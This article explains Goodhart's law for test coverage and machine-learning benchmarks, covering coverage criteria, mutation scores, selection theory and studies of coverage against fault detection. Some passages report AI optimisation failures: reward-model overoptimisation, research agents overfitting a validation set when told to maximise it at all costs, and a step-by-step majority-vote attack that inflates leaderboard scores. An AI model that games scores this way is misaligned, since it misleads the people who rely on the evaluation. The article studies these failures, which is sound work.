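# Goodhart's law in testing: what happens to coverage metrics and benchmarks when they are optimised

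## What coverage and benchmark scores measure, and what they are taken to show

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It comes from monetary economics, but the same situation arises wherever people base decisions on a number that stands in for what they care about. Software testing and machine learning both depend on such numbers. A tester wants to know whether a set of tests would catch the mistakes in a program but has no direct way to find out, so they measure coverage, which is how much of the program the tests run. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can reason or write code counts its correct answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions. Both measures began as ways of judging finished work, but programs now generate tests to raise coverage, and developers train and select models to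 raise benchmark scores. The evidence is mixed on how informative these measures remain when they are optimised in this way.

### Tests, faults and oracles

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A test suite is a set of tests that developers run together. A fault, or bug, is a defect in the program's code, and a failure is an execution in which a fault leads to wrong output. A program can contain a fault for years without failing if nobody gives it an input that triggers the fault.

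A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. It is usually an assertion, a line in the test that compares the output with an expected value and fails if they differ. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect as a bottleneck for test automation. How hard this is depends on the kind of failure. *Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) points out that detecting a crash is trivial, while the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another that already works.

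The same essay explains why testers fall back on coverage. They want to know whether a suite will detect enough bugs, but answering that directly requires a list of all the faults in the program, and anyone who had that list would not need to test. Testers can measure coverage without the list, even when every test passes, which is when it is hardest to tell whether the suite is weak or the program is sound.

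### Four measures on one program

The function below works out a delivery fee. Delivery costs 5, but it is free for orders of 50 or more and for members.

```
def fee(total, member):
    charge = 5
    if total >= 50 or member:
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Line coverage is nearly the same, but counts lines instead of statements. The function has four statements, and one test, with an order of 60 from a non-member, executes all of them, so statement coverage is 100%.

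Branch coverage is the fraction of branches that the tests take, where a branch is one of the ways execution can leave a decision. The `if` has two branches, and the single test takes only the true one, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test, with an order of 20 from a non-member, takes the false one. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but the reverse is not true, since the single test executes every statement and only half the branches.

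The customer is not a member in either test, so a programmer who had forgotten to write `or member` would pass both. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires a further test that would catch the omission. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, defines a condition as a true-or-false expression with no logical operators, such as `total >= 50`, and a decision as the whole expression made up of conditions and operators. Under MC/DC, tests must pass through every entry and exit point of the program, give every condition and every decision both outcomes, and show that each condition independently affects the outcome of its decision. Testers show this independence by changing one condition while holding the others fixed. For n conditions joined by "or", this takes n+1 tests: one with every condition false, then one for each condition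 with only that condition true. Ten conditions need 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. The fee function needs three tests, and the missing test is an order of 20 from a member. Aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical airborne software.

To compute a mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, and counts how many of these mutants the tests detect, or "kill". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines the score as the percentage of mutants killed, excluding those equivalent to the original program. Equivalent mutants are excluded because no test can distinguish them from the original. For example, if totals are whole numbers, `total > 49` behaves exactly like `total >= 50`.

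This example uses five mutants of the fee function. One replaces `>=` with `>`, one replaces `or` with `and`, one deletes `or member`, one changes the 5 to a 6, and one changes the 0 to a 1. If each test asserts the right fee, the four measures grow as follows.

| Test added to the suite | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 60, non-member | 100% | 50% | not met | 2 of 5 |
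| Order of 20, non-member | 100% | 100% | not met | 3 of 5 |
| Order of 20, member | 100% | 100% | met | 4 of 5 |
| Order of 50, non-member | 100% | 100% | met | 5 of 5 |

In this example, each stricter criterion led to a test that killed another mutant, which illustrates the argument for coverage. The mutant that survives longest charges the wrong fee only on an order of exactly 50, and none of the three structural criteria requires a test with that order.

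Mutants are stand-ins for real faults, and Groce and colleagues warn that they may make coverage look like a better measure of fault detection than it is. Most tools spread mutants evenly over a program's statements, and a test can kill a mutant only by running its line, so coverage and mutation score are bound to correlate to some extent. It is not known whether real faults are spread as evenly.

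### How full coverage can miss a fault

For a test to expose a fault, it must execute the faulty code, the execution must produce a wrong intermediate value, that error must reach the output, and the oracle must detect it. Structural coverage measures only the first of these conditions. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) illustrates the second with a program that converts two hexadecimal digits to a character by multiplying the first digit by 16 and adding the second. Suppose the programmer typed 6 instead of 16. A test whose first digit is 0 would execute the faulty line but still get the right answer, because multiplying 0 by either number gives 0.

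The chain can also break at its last link, when the test has no oracle. This test of the fee function satisfies statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC:

```
def test_fee():
    fee(60, False)
    fee(20, False)
    fee(20, True)
```

A test without assertions passes even if the function it calls charges everyone the wrong amount, and fails only if the code crashes. *Assertion Free Testing* (Fowler, 2004) describes a large consultancy that proudly showed a client passing tests for every public method, none of which contained an assertion. Fowler heard the story from a friend of a friend, so it is weak evidence that this happens often, but anyone can reproduce the effect. For thinkinglabs' *the-100percent-code-coverage-fallacy*, a programmer wrote a small exercise program with proper tests and then deleted every assertion. Line coverage stayed at 12 out of 12 lines, but the tests detected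 none of the 14 changes that a mutation tool made to the code.

That zero depends on how the tool counts dead mutants. Zhu and colleagues define a mutant as dead when its output differs from the original program's on some test, so the original serves as the oracle and a suite without assertions could still score well. The tool in the demonstration counted a mutant as dead only if a test failed. A mutation score depends on the assertions only under this stricter definition.

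Better assertions do not help with code that nobody wrote. In a 2008 note on its testing blog, Google gave an example that comes to this:

```
code = call()    # FATAL, RECOVERABLE or SUCCESS
if code == FATAL:
    shut_down()
else:
    carry_on()
```

A program calls a function that can return success, a recoverable error or a fatal error, but it handles only success and the fatal error. After a recoverable error, it carries on as if the call had succeeded. Testers call this a missing-path fault. One test with a success and one with a fatal error give 100% coverage. A test with the recoverable error would expose the bug but add nothing to coverage, so anyone trimming the suite by coverage would remove it as redundant. Structural coverage is the fraction of existing code that the tests exercise, so missing code doesn't lower it.

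### Judging a suite and generating one

An adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a test suite is thorough enough, such as "every branch must run". Zhu and colleagues set out three ways to formalise one. A stopping rule takes a program, a specification and a test set, and returns true if testing can stop or false if it should continue. A measurement returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. A generator takes only the program and the specification, and returns every test set that satisfies the criterion.

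They correctly note that generators and acceptors, the functions that judge a given set, are mathematically equivalent, since each determines the other. But this equivalence only concerns which suites qualify. Which of the qualifying suites a tester ends up with depends on how the tester produces it, and most of the later evidence deals with this difficulty.

In the fee function example, a suite with orders of 60, 20 and 20 and another with orders of 50, 49 and 49 both score 100% on MC/DC, with the last order in each coming from a member. The first suite kills four of the five mutants, and the second kills all five. A tester who works from the written rule ("free for orders of 50 or more") will probably try 50 and 49, because people make mistakes at boundaries, and measuring coverage afterwards will confirm that the suite is thorough. A program that searches for any inputs that satisfy MC/DC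 does not favour 50 over 60 or 900. If careful testers write most of a company's suites, full coverage will be associated with good fault detection there, but much of that association will come from habits that the criterion doesn't require.

*Structural Testing* takes a similar practical position. Code structure should not be the main basis for choosing tests, but it helps to find what a suite built from the specification has left out. An unexecuted line may point to a case that the programmer introduced and the specification never mentioned, such as two entries colliding in a hash table. Thinking about what each gap means is already a mild form of generating tests from the coverage criterion. At the other extreme, Groce and colleagues describe automated systems in which a search procedure tries to maximise branch coverage itself.

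### The machine-learning counterpart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which different groups use to compare their models. The answer key is its oracle. In software testing, coverage measures the tests, and developers raise it by changing them. To raise a benchmark score, developers instead change the model it measures, while the questions stay the same.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large enough model can memorise those examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on others. Researchers therefore keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of both training and tuning. If these are a random sample of the cases the model will later be used on, and nobody used them to build the model, the score on them is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new cases. For accuracy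 p on n examples, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), or 0.4 percentage points for a model that is right 80% of the time on 10,000 examples.

Coverage has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the exact relationship between an adequacy criterion and the correctness of software that passes the tests "remains unclear". The guarantee for held-out sets covers only new cases drawn like the old ones, so it does not support the broader claims people base on the scores, such as that a model "can reason". It also no longer holds once developers compare many versions of a model on the held-out set and keep the one that scores best, because they have then used the set to build the model.

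### Three statements of the law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary targets to guide policy, and each country chose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the episode, he recalls that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have explained some decline, but that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to propose, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, the "law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, and says that it rested on limited observation and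 no deeper analysis.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His closest example to benchmarks is school achievement tests. He thought these can be good indicators as long as teachers teach in the ordinary way and aim for broad ability. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", the scores stop being good indicators and the teaching suffers. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains had taught the answers to items on the final test.

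The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was discussing the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), and was restating a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who wrote on accountability. Her version is the catchiest of the three and the strongest. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse and Campbell that corruption grows with use, whereas Strathern wrote that the measure ceases to be good. The more cautious wordings are the ones worth testing, because an experiment can find out how far a measure weakens and under what kind of pressure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark that writers have stretched the term until its meaning may be ambiguous, and they separate several ways in which a measure can fail.

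### Honest optimisation, gaming and cheating

Campbell's law covers both cheating and gaming, though his examples make it sound like a law about dishonesty. The Texarkana contractors cheated, as does a developer who trains a model on the benchmark's own questions and conceals it. Gaming stays within the letter of the rules, as when a team that must reach 100% coverage writes tests without assertions, knowing that they check nothing. The line between the two is not always clear, and Campbell reported that people were still arguing over whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar items from other tests. Those who set a target may also have little desire to police it since, as Goodhart observed in *Goodhart's law*, they want to be able to claim success.

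In honest optimisation, someone raises the measure by means they sincerely expect to improve the thing behind it. This can also produce tests without assertions. Pitest's *Weak tests*, a page from the makers of a mutation-testing tool, attributes some of them to programmers who switch to a new testing library and forget that it needs a separate verification step. The search program that settled on orders of 60 and 20 broke no rule and had no intentions, yet its suite missed a fault that an equally "adequate" suite would have caught, and even strict rules against cheating would not have changed that.

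## Theory: why selecting on a measure weakens it

A tester who keeps the suite with the highest coverage and a developer who keeps the model with the highest benchmark score expect the winner to be good at something the number does not measure directly. Whether they are right depends on why the number and that quality were statistically related before anyone selected on the number. Manheim and Garrabrant call the collapse of this relationship under optimisation a Goodhart effect, and they describe four mechanisms that can cause it. The list began as Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

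### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism requires only a noisy measure. Suppose a company scores each of twenty test suites on its own random sample of fifty mutants and keeps the best. The winner is probably one of the better suites, but it probably also drew a favourable sample, so its score will tend to fall on fresh mutants. The same happens to the best of twenty models on a short benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this affects every imperfect measure, because selecting for a high value means selecting partly for error.

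The extremal mechanism appears when selection goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A benchmark has a similar limit if its answer key is wrong on 3% of questions. Up to 97%, a higher score can mean a better model. A model that answers everything correctly scores 97%, and one that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes. Coverage has such a limit in programs with defensive checks for states that cannot currently arise. No test can reach the code that handles those states, so of two otherwise similar programs, the one with 100% coverage may be the one without the checks. A milder version comes from fitting too simple a rule, as when a team plots faults caught against coverage between 40% and 70%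 and extends a straight line to 100% without any data above 70%.

The causal mechanism applies when people change the measure instead of only selecting by it. If coverage correlates with fault detection mainly because careful testers achieve both, a test generator that raises coverage without that care may not improve fault detection. For benchmarks that use an automatic grader, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the grader may come to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

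Garrabrant points out that causal failures disappear when people only choose among things that already exist, since choosing an algorithm for its score does not change how well it performs. These failures therefore do not occur when a tester uses coverage to pick among suites that colleagues wrote without thinking about coverage, but they can occur when the tester uses coverage to generate the suite.

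The adversarial mechanism requires somebody with different goals. It covers gaming, such as writing tests without assertions to reach a target, and cheating, such as training on a benchmark's questions. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story from colonial India, where officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A search program has no goals of this kind, so when it reaches full coverage with uninformative inputs, the failure is causal or extremal.

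*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that regressional error does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart described relationships that broke after banks began to steer by them, whereas measurement error is there from the start. But a score that drops on a re-test looks like gaming to anyone who has not worked out how large a drop luck alone would produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, calls the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism.

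### How much luck inflates the winner

To calculate the size of the regressional effect, let V be a candidate's true quality, e the measurement error, and M = V + e the score. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that a candidate of average quality has V = 0.

To predict V from M, look for the multiple b·M that leaves a remainder, V − b·M, with no correlation to M. The covariance of this remainder with M is var(V) − b·(var(V) + var(e)), which is zero when b = var(V)/(var(V) + var(e)). For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score, and

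E[V | M = m] = m · var(V) / (var(V) + var(e)).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If V and e both have variance 1, the fraction is one half, so on average quality and luck each account for half of any given score.

The candidates' scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score among 1,000 candidates is about 4.6 on average. The expected true quality of that candidate is about 2.3. Selecting on V directly would find a candidate at about 3.2. The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, but selecting on it still captures about 70% of the available gain.

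The correlation between M and V is also weaker among the selected candidates. It is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 within the top 1% by score, because these candidates have similar scores and differ mostly in ways the score does not capture. An observer who looked only at this group would conclude that the measure had stopped working, even though nobody had gamed it.

Under these assumptions the best choice is still the candidate with the highest score, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, and the only mistake would be to take that score as its true value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount if the two variances are known. If they aren't, someone can measure the winner again with independent error, and the expected result is 2.3. Garrabrant observes that people do this when they set data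 aside for testing.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors do limited harm to selection because very large ones almost never occur. Now suppose that a bug in the grading script also gives one candidate in 100 a bonus unrelated to quality. Every bonus exceeds any score achieved without one, and the bonuses vary so widely that the candidate with the largest bonus wins. On average, the winner is then no better than a candidate picked at random.

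| Candidates | Winning score, normal error only | Winner's expected quality, normal error only | Winner's expected quality with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

A wider search always finds a better candidate when the error is normal, but it can do worse when the bug is present. A search over ten candidates usually includes none affected by the bug, so it does some good. A search over 1,000 almost certainly includes several and brings no improvement.

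Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When two independent draws from such a distribution have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is very large. The theorem assumes that V and e are independent, V has a finite mean, and e has a sufficiently heavier tail than V and meets a condition slightly stricter than heavy-tailedness. Under these assumptions, E[V | V + e ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average over all candidates, as the threshold t rises, so extreme selection gains nothing. If instead the tail of e falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected candidates grows without bound as t rises.

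El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

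Even when the error has light tails, stricter selection can stop raising expected quality if the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality V is standard normal, and the score is exact for candidates with V above 1 or below −1. For candidates in between, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. A very high score almost always belongs to one of these candidates with a large positive error, so stricter selection cannot keep raising expected quality. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0. The limit is 1, because candidates with V just below 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score, but the counterexample still holds.

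Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of real graders' scores. They used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings), to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Other researchers had already seen quality fall when they optimised hard against such graders, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality.

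Coverage, mutation score and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so theorems about thresholds that rise without limit apply to them only approximately. In practice, it matters whether the top candidates scored highly because of their quality or because of unusual measurement errors. Once several suites reach 100% coverage, coverage can no longer distinguish between them.

### Reusing a held-out test set

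Held-out test sets are themselves measures with an error, and the error can grow as developers reuse them. Consider first a list of k models that someone drew up before seeing any test scores, and a test set of n examples. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to any of the k models is at most the sum, 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting the sum to 5% and solving for ε gives

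ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The worst error grows roughly as √(log k / n) for k models and n examples, so the margin for a million models is little more than twice the margin for one.

The calculation fails when developers build new models in response to earlier scores. A different test set would have produced different scores and led them to build different models, so there is no fixed list of models to sum over. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of models a developer might have tried, across all possible datasets, can grow exponentially even if the number actually tried is small.

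Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the resulting error can become. They describe an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition by someone who knows nothing about the subject. If the test consists of n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
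4. For each question, submit the answer that the majority of the remaining lists gave.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists of answers, scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 500 or so lists that score above 50% will average about 50.6%. A majority vote among them combines their small advantages and is right about 61% of the time on these questions, though the attacker would still score 50% on new ones. Keeping the best of the 1,000 lists, which is selection from a fixed list, would have given a score of only about 52.6%.

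In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount on the order of √(k/n), and it needs only one adaptive step, because the first k submissions are chosen without using the scores. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the public ranking. The attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Rounding the published scores helps only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 points here. Kaggle, the competition platform they studied, rounded to five decimal places.

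### Limiting what the scores reveal

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their Ladder mechanism shows competitors only the best score so far, and updates it only when a submission improves on it by more than a set step. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

```
best = 0
for model in submissions:
    score = accuracy(model, hidden_answers)
    if score > best + step:
        best = round_to_nearest(score, step)
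    publish(best)
```

In the majority-vote attack, almost no random list improves on the best score by a full step, so the attacker sees the same number again and cannot tell which lists did slightly better than chance.

The proof is a counting argument. With a step of η, the published score can rise only about 1/η times. A complete record of the feedback lists only when the score rose and the values it took, so there are comparatively few possible records. A competitor's next model can depend on the hidden answers only through this record, so there are also few possible models, and the earlier sum over a fixed list of models applies again. The error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is larger than for models fixed in advance but grows only with the logarithm of k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n).

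The guarantee covers only the best score so far. A competitor whose model is better by less than a step gets no credit, and most submissions never receive a score of their own. The step size is also hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that publishes a new score whenever the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. Multiple accounts weaken the protection because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples sufficient for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

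*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which also answers questions about models that are not the best so far. The analyst may do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training-set answer, and the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added. After a set number of these held-out answers, it stops answering queries.

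The noise hides the influence of any single held-out example. This property is called differential privacy because it comes from research on protecting personal data. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees the held-out data only through this noise is very unlikely to overfit to it. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of queries that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n².

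A demonstration of the Thresholdout method used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label, dropped those whose correlation did not also appear in the held-out set, and combined the rest into a classifier. When the analyst picked 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the same procedure did not overfit to the held-out set. It also still found a good classifier in a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information about the label.

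The experiment used smaller parameters than the proof requires. With the budget set to one, the proof requires about 1.7 million held-out examples to keep 1,000 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Thresholdout is therefore more useful as evidence that safe reuse is possible than as a method for ordinary benchmarks.

Few benchmarks use such mechanisms, but developers' ordinary behaviour may give similar protection. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who consult the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the counting argument to the models themselves. Few models can be built from short descriptions, so a held-out set of moderate size is enough to evaluate all of them at once.

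The researchers tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent tuned models using scores on a validation set, a second described the result in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the model from only the prompt and the training data. Across eight datasets, 32 tokens were enough to reproduce most of the performance. The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the model scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on separate held-out data, and this gap disappeared when another agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt.

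Bertran and colleagues also calculated margins for a stricter Ladder that reveals only whether each model beat the previous best. With 5,000 examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement.

These arguments are weaker for benchmarks that report many scores, because a model can be the best in many different ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose how to weight several criteria. The necessary test-set size grows as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but as √k once that number reaches the order of log k.

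Allouah and Duchi also ran a majority-vote attack on copies of four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions. The attacker saw a submission's task scores only if no earlier submission had dominated it across the tasks. In 95% of trials, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, compared with 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new records in a single overall score. They leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary development.

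### When optimising a measure helps

Selecting on a measure is useful when the measure's errors have light tails and do not depend on quality. The winner's score is then too high, but the winner is still the best choice given the scores. Selecting on a reused test set is fairly safe if developers listed the models beforehand or learned little from earlier scores. Acting to raise a score is useful when it improves the quality being measured, as when a model's benchmark score rises because the model has become better at arithmetic. None of this holds if people with other goals can control the measure's errors.

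Moderate optimisation can also help where extreme optimisation would not, as the search over ten candidates did in the grading-bug example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". However little information about the true goal goes into a reward, there is some flawed reward that would lead a sufficiently constrained agent to improve on the present state of affairs. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same reward would cause a catastrophe. To avoid extremal failures, *Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly recommends choosing an option with a high value, but not one so high that it lies outside the familiar range.

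Coverage has an advantage over many other proxies because a test cannot expose a fault in code it does not run. Raising coverage from 20% to 80% therefore makes it possible to find more faults, even with mediocre tests. Adding tests also does not stop existing ones from catching the faults they caught before. Optimising coverage does harm mainly when generated tests replace better ones, or when a high figure persuades a team to stop testing early. By contrast, training a model for one task can make it worse at another.

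Theory alone cannot determine how large any of these effects are in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal account that does not assume goal and error are independent, but applying it to a particular benchmark or coverage criterion requires measuring how the two are related. The bounds for reused test sets describe the worst case, and real developers rarely submit random answers and combine them by vote. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) contrasts the measurable overfitting that theory predicts with re-test results that researchers mostly attribute to differences in the new data. For coverage, the crucial unknown is how much of its association with fault detection is causal. To find out, researchers have to compare suites with the same coverage but different origins, some written by people from the specification and others generated by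 a program to reach the coverage target.

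## Correlational studies: does higher coverage go with better fault detection?

Most researchers who study coverage have taken existing test suites, measured the coverage of each, and checked whether the suites with higher coverage also found more faults. Their results conflict. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, surveyed twelve earlier studies. Eight had found some link between coverage and fault detection beyond the fact that bigger suites do better on both, but its strength varied, and some found it only at very high coverage. Nearly all had used small or synthetic programs.

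### Random samples from five large programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with 628 to 7,947 developer-written tests. From each program's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough. They measured the coverage of each of the resulting 31,000 suites and counted the mutants it killed.

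They turned the count into two scores. The raw score is the share of all the program's non-equivalent mutants that the suite kills. The normalised score is the share it kills of the mutants on lines it executes. Suppose a program has 1,000 non-equivalent mutants, spread evenly across its code. A suite with 50% coverage and a normalised score of 80% kills 400 of them, for a raw score of 40%. A suite with 60% coverage and a normalised score of 70% kills 420, for a raw score of 42%. The second suite finds more faults, but the first checks the code it runs more thoroughly. Normalising removes the automatic link between running code and killing mutants, but it also leaves out the main benefit of coverage, which is that the tests reach more code.

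To compare coverage with these scores, Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's τ, which depends only on rank order. It takes every pair of suites and subtracts the share of pairs in which coverage and score disagree about which suite is better from the share in which they agree. A τ of 0.8 therefore means that they agree on 90% of pairs, and a τ of 0 that they agree on half. With suites of all sizes mixed together, the values for statement coverage were mostly high:

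| Program | τ with raw score | τ with normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (reads and writes Microsoft documents) | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler (optimises JavaScript) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB (database) | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart (draws charts) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time (handles dates and times) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The correlation always fell when the comparison was limited to suites of the same size. For Joda Time, it fell from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. In general, the correlation among suites of the same size was moderate for the raw score and low for the normalised score.

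Suite size alone could explain the first result for Joda Time, but not all of it for Apache POI. Joda Time had suites of seven sizes, so about six-sevenths of all pairs contain two suites of different sizes. If the larger suite always had the higher coverage and the higher score, and coverage were unrelated to score among suites of equal size, τ would be 0.86. The actual values were 0.85 and 0.80. Apache POI had six sizes, so the same assumptions give 0.83. The observed value for the raw score was much higher, at 0.94, which is consistent with the correlation that remained at fixed size.

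HSQLDB's negative value means its larger suites ran a lot of extra code without killing many of the mutants in it. But HSQLDB is an odd case, because its full suite ran only 27% of the statements yet killed 99.6% of the mutants, which is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in code the tests ran.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also found that statement, decision and modified condition coverage ranked the suites almost identically, with τ above 0.9 between each pair of measures. They inferred that stricter criteria add little, and that the aviation rule requiring MC/DC may raise costs without raising quality. But even the developers' full suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, so the study included no suites that came close to meeting such a rule.

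### One suite from each of 232 projects

At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported a strong correlation in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They argued that developers rarely have several suites to choose between and instead want to know whether the one they have is good enough. They therefore collected Java projects from GitHub and measured the coverage and raw mutation score of each project's own suite. For the 232 projects with both figures, τ between statement coverage and mutation score was 0.82, which means that the two measures ranked roughly 91% of project pairs in the same order. A project's mutation score was on average about 0.87 times its statement coverage. Branch coverage predicted the score slightly less well, and adding project size or code complexity did not improve the prediction from statement coverage.

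Gopinath and colleagues also reported an R² of 0.94, which makes the fit look better than it was. R² normally compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average every time. They forced their line through zero, and their R² compares it with guessing a mutation score of zero for every project, which is much easier to beat. Coverage was much less useful for ranking the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage. R² for these projects was still 0.95, but τ fell to 0.46, or agreement on about 73% of pairs.

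The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Across hundreds of projects, coverage ranges from almost 0% to almost 100%, and a suite that runs 10% of a program cannot kill many more than 10% of its mutants. Random suites of 300 tests from one program differ much less in coverage. Coverage can therefore distinguish a barely tested project from a well-tested one even if it does little to rank similar suites for the same program. Gligoric, Groce and colleagues had compared suites for the same program in 2013, in *Comparing Non-adequate Test Suites using Coverage Criteria*, using 26 Java and C programs. Several criteria predicted mutation scores well, and branch coverage was among the best. But Inozemtseva and Holmes noted that for the four large programs in that study, suite size alone also predicted the score well.

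Coverage was a weaker predictor of bugs that reached users. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues compared coverage with the number of bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation, even when they measured bugs relative to the size or complexity of the code. This result is hard to interpret because popular projects attract more bug reports, and teams may write more tests where they expect bugs. Coverage could therefore prevent bugs without any correlation appearing.

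### Mutation score and real faults

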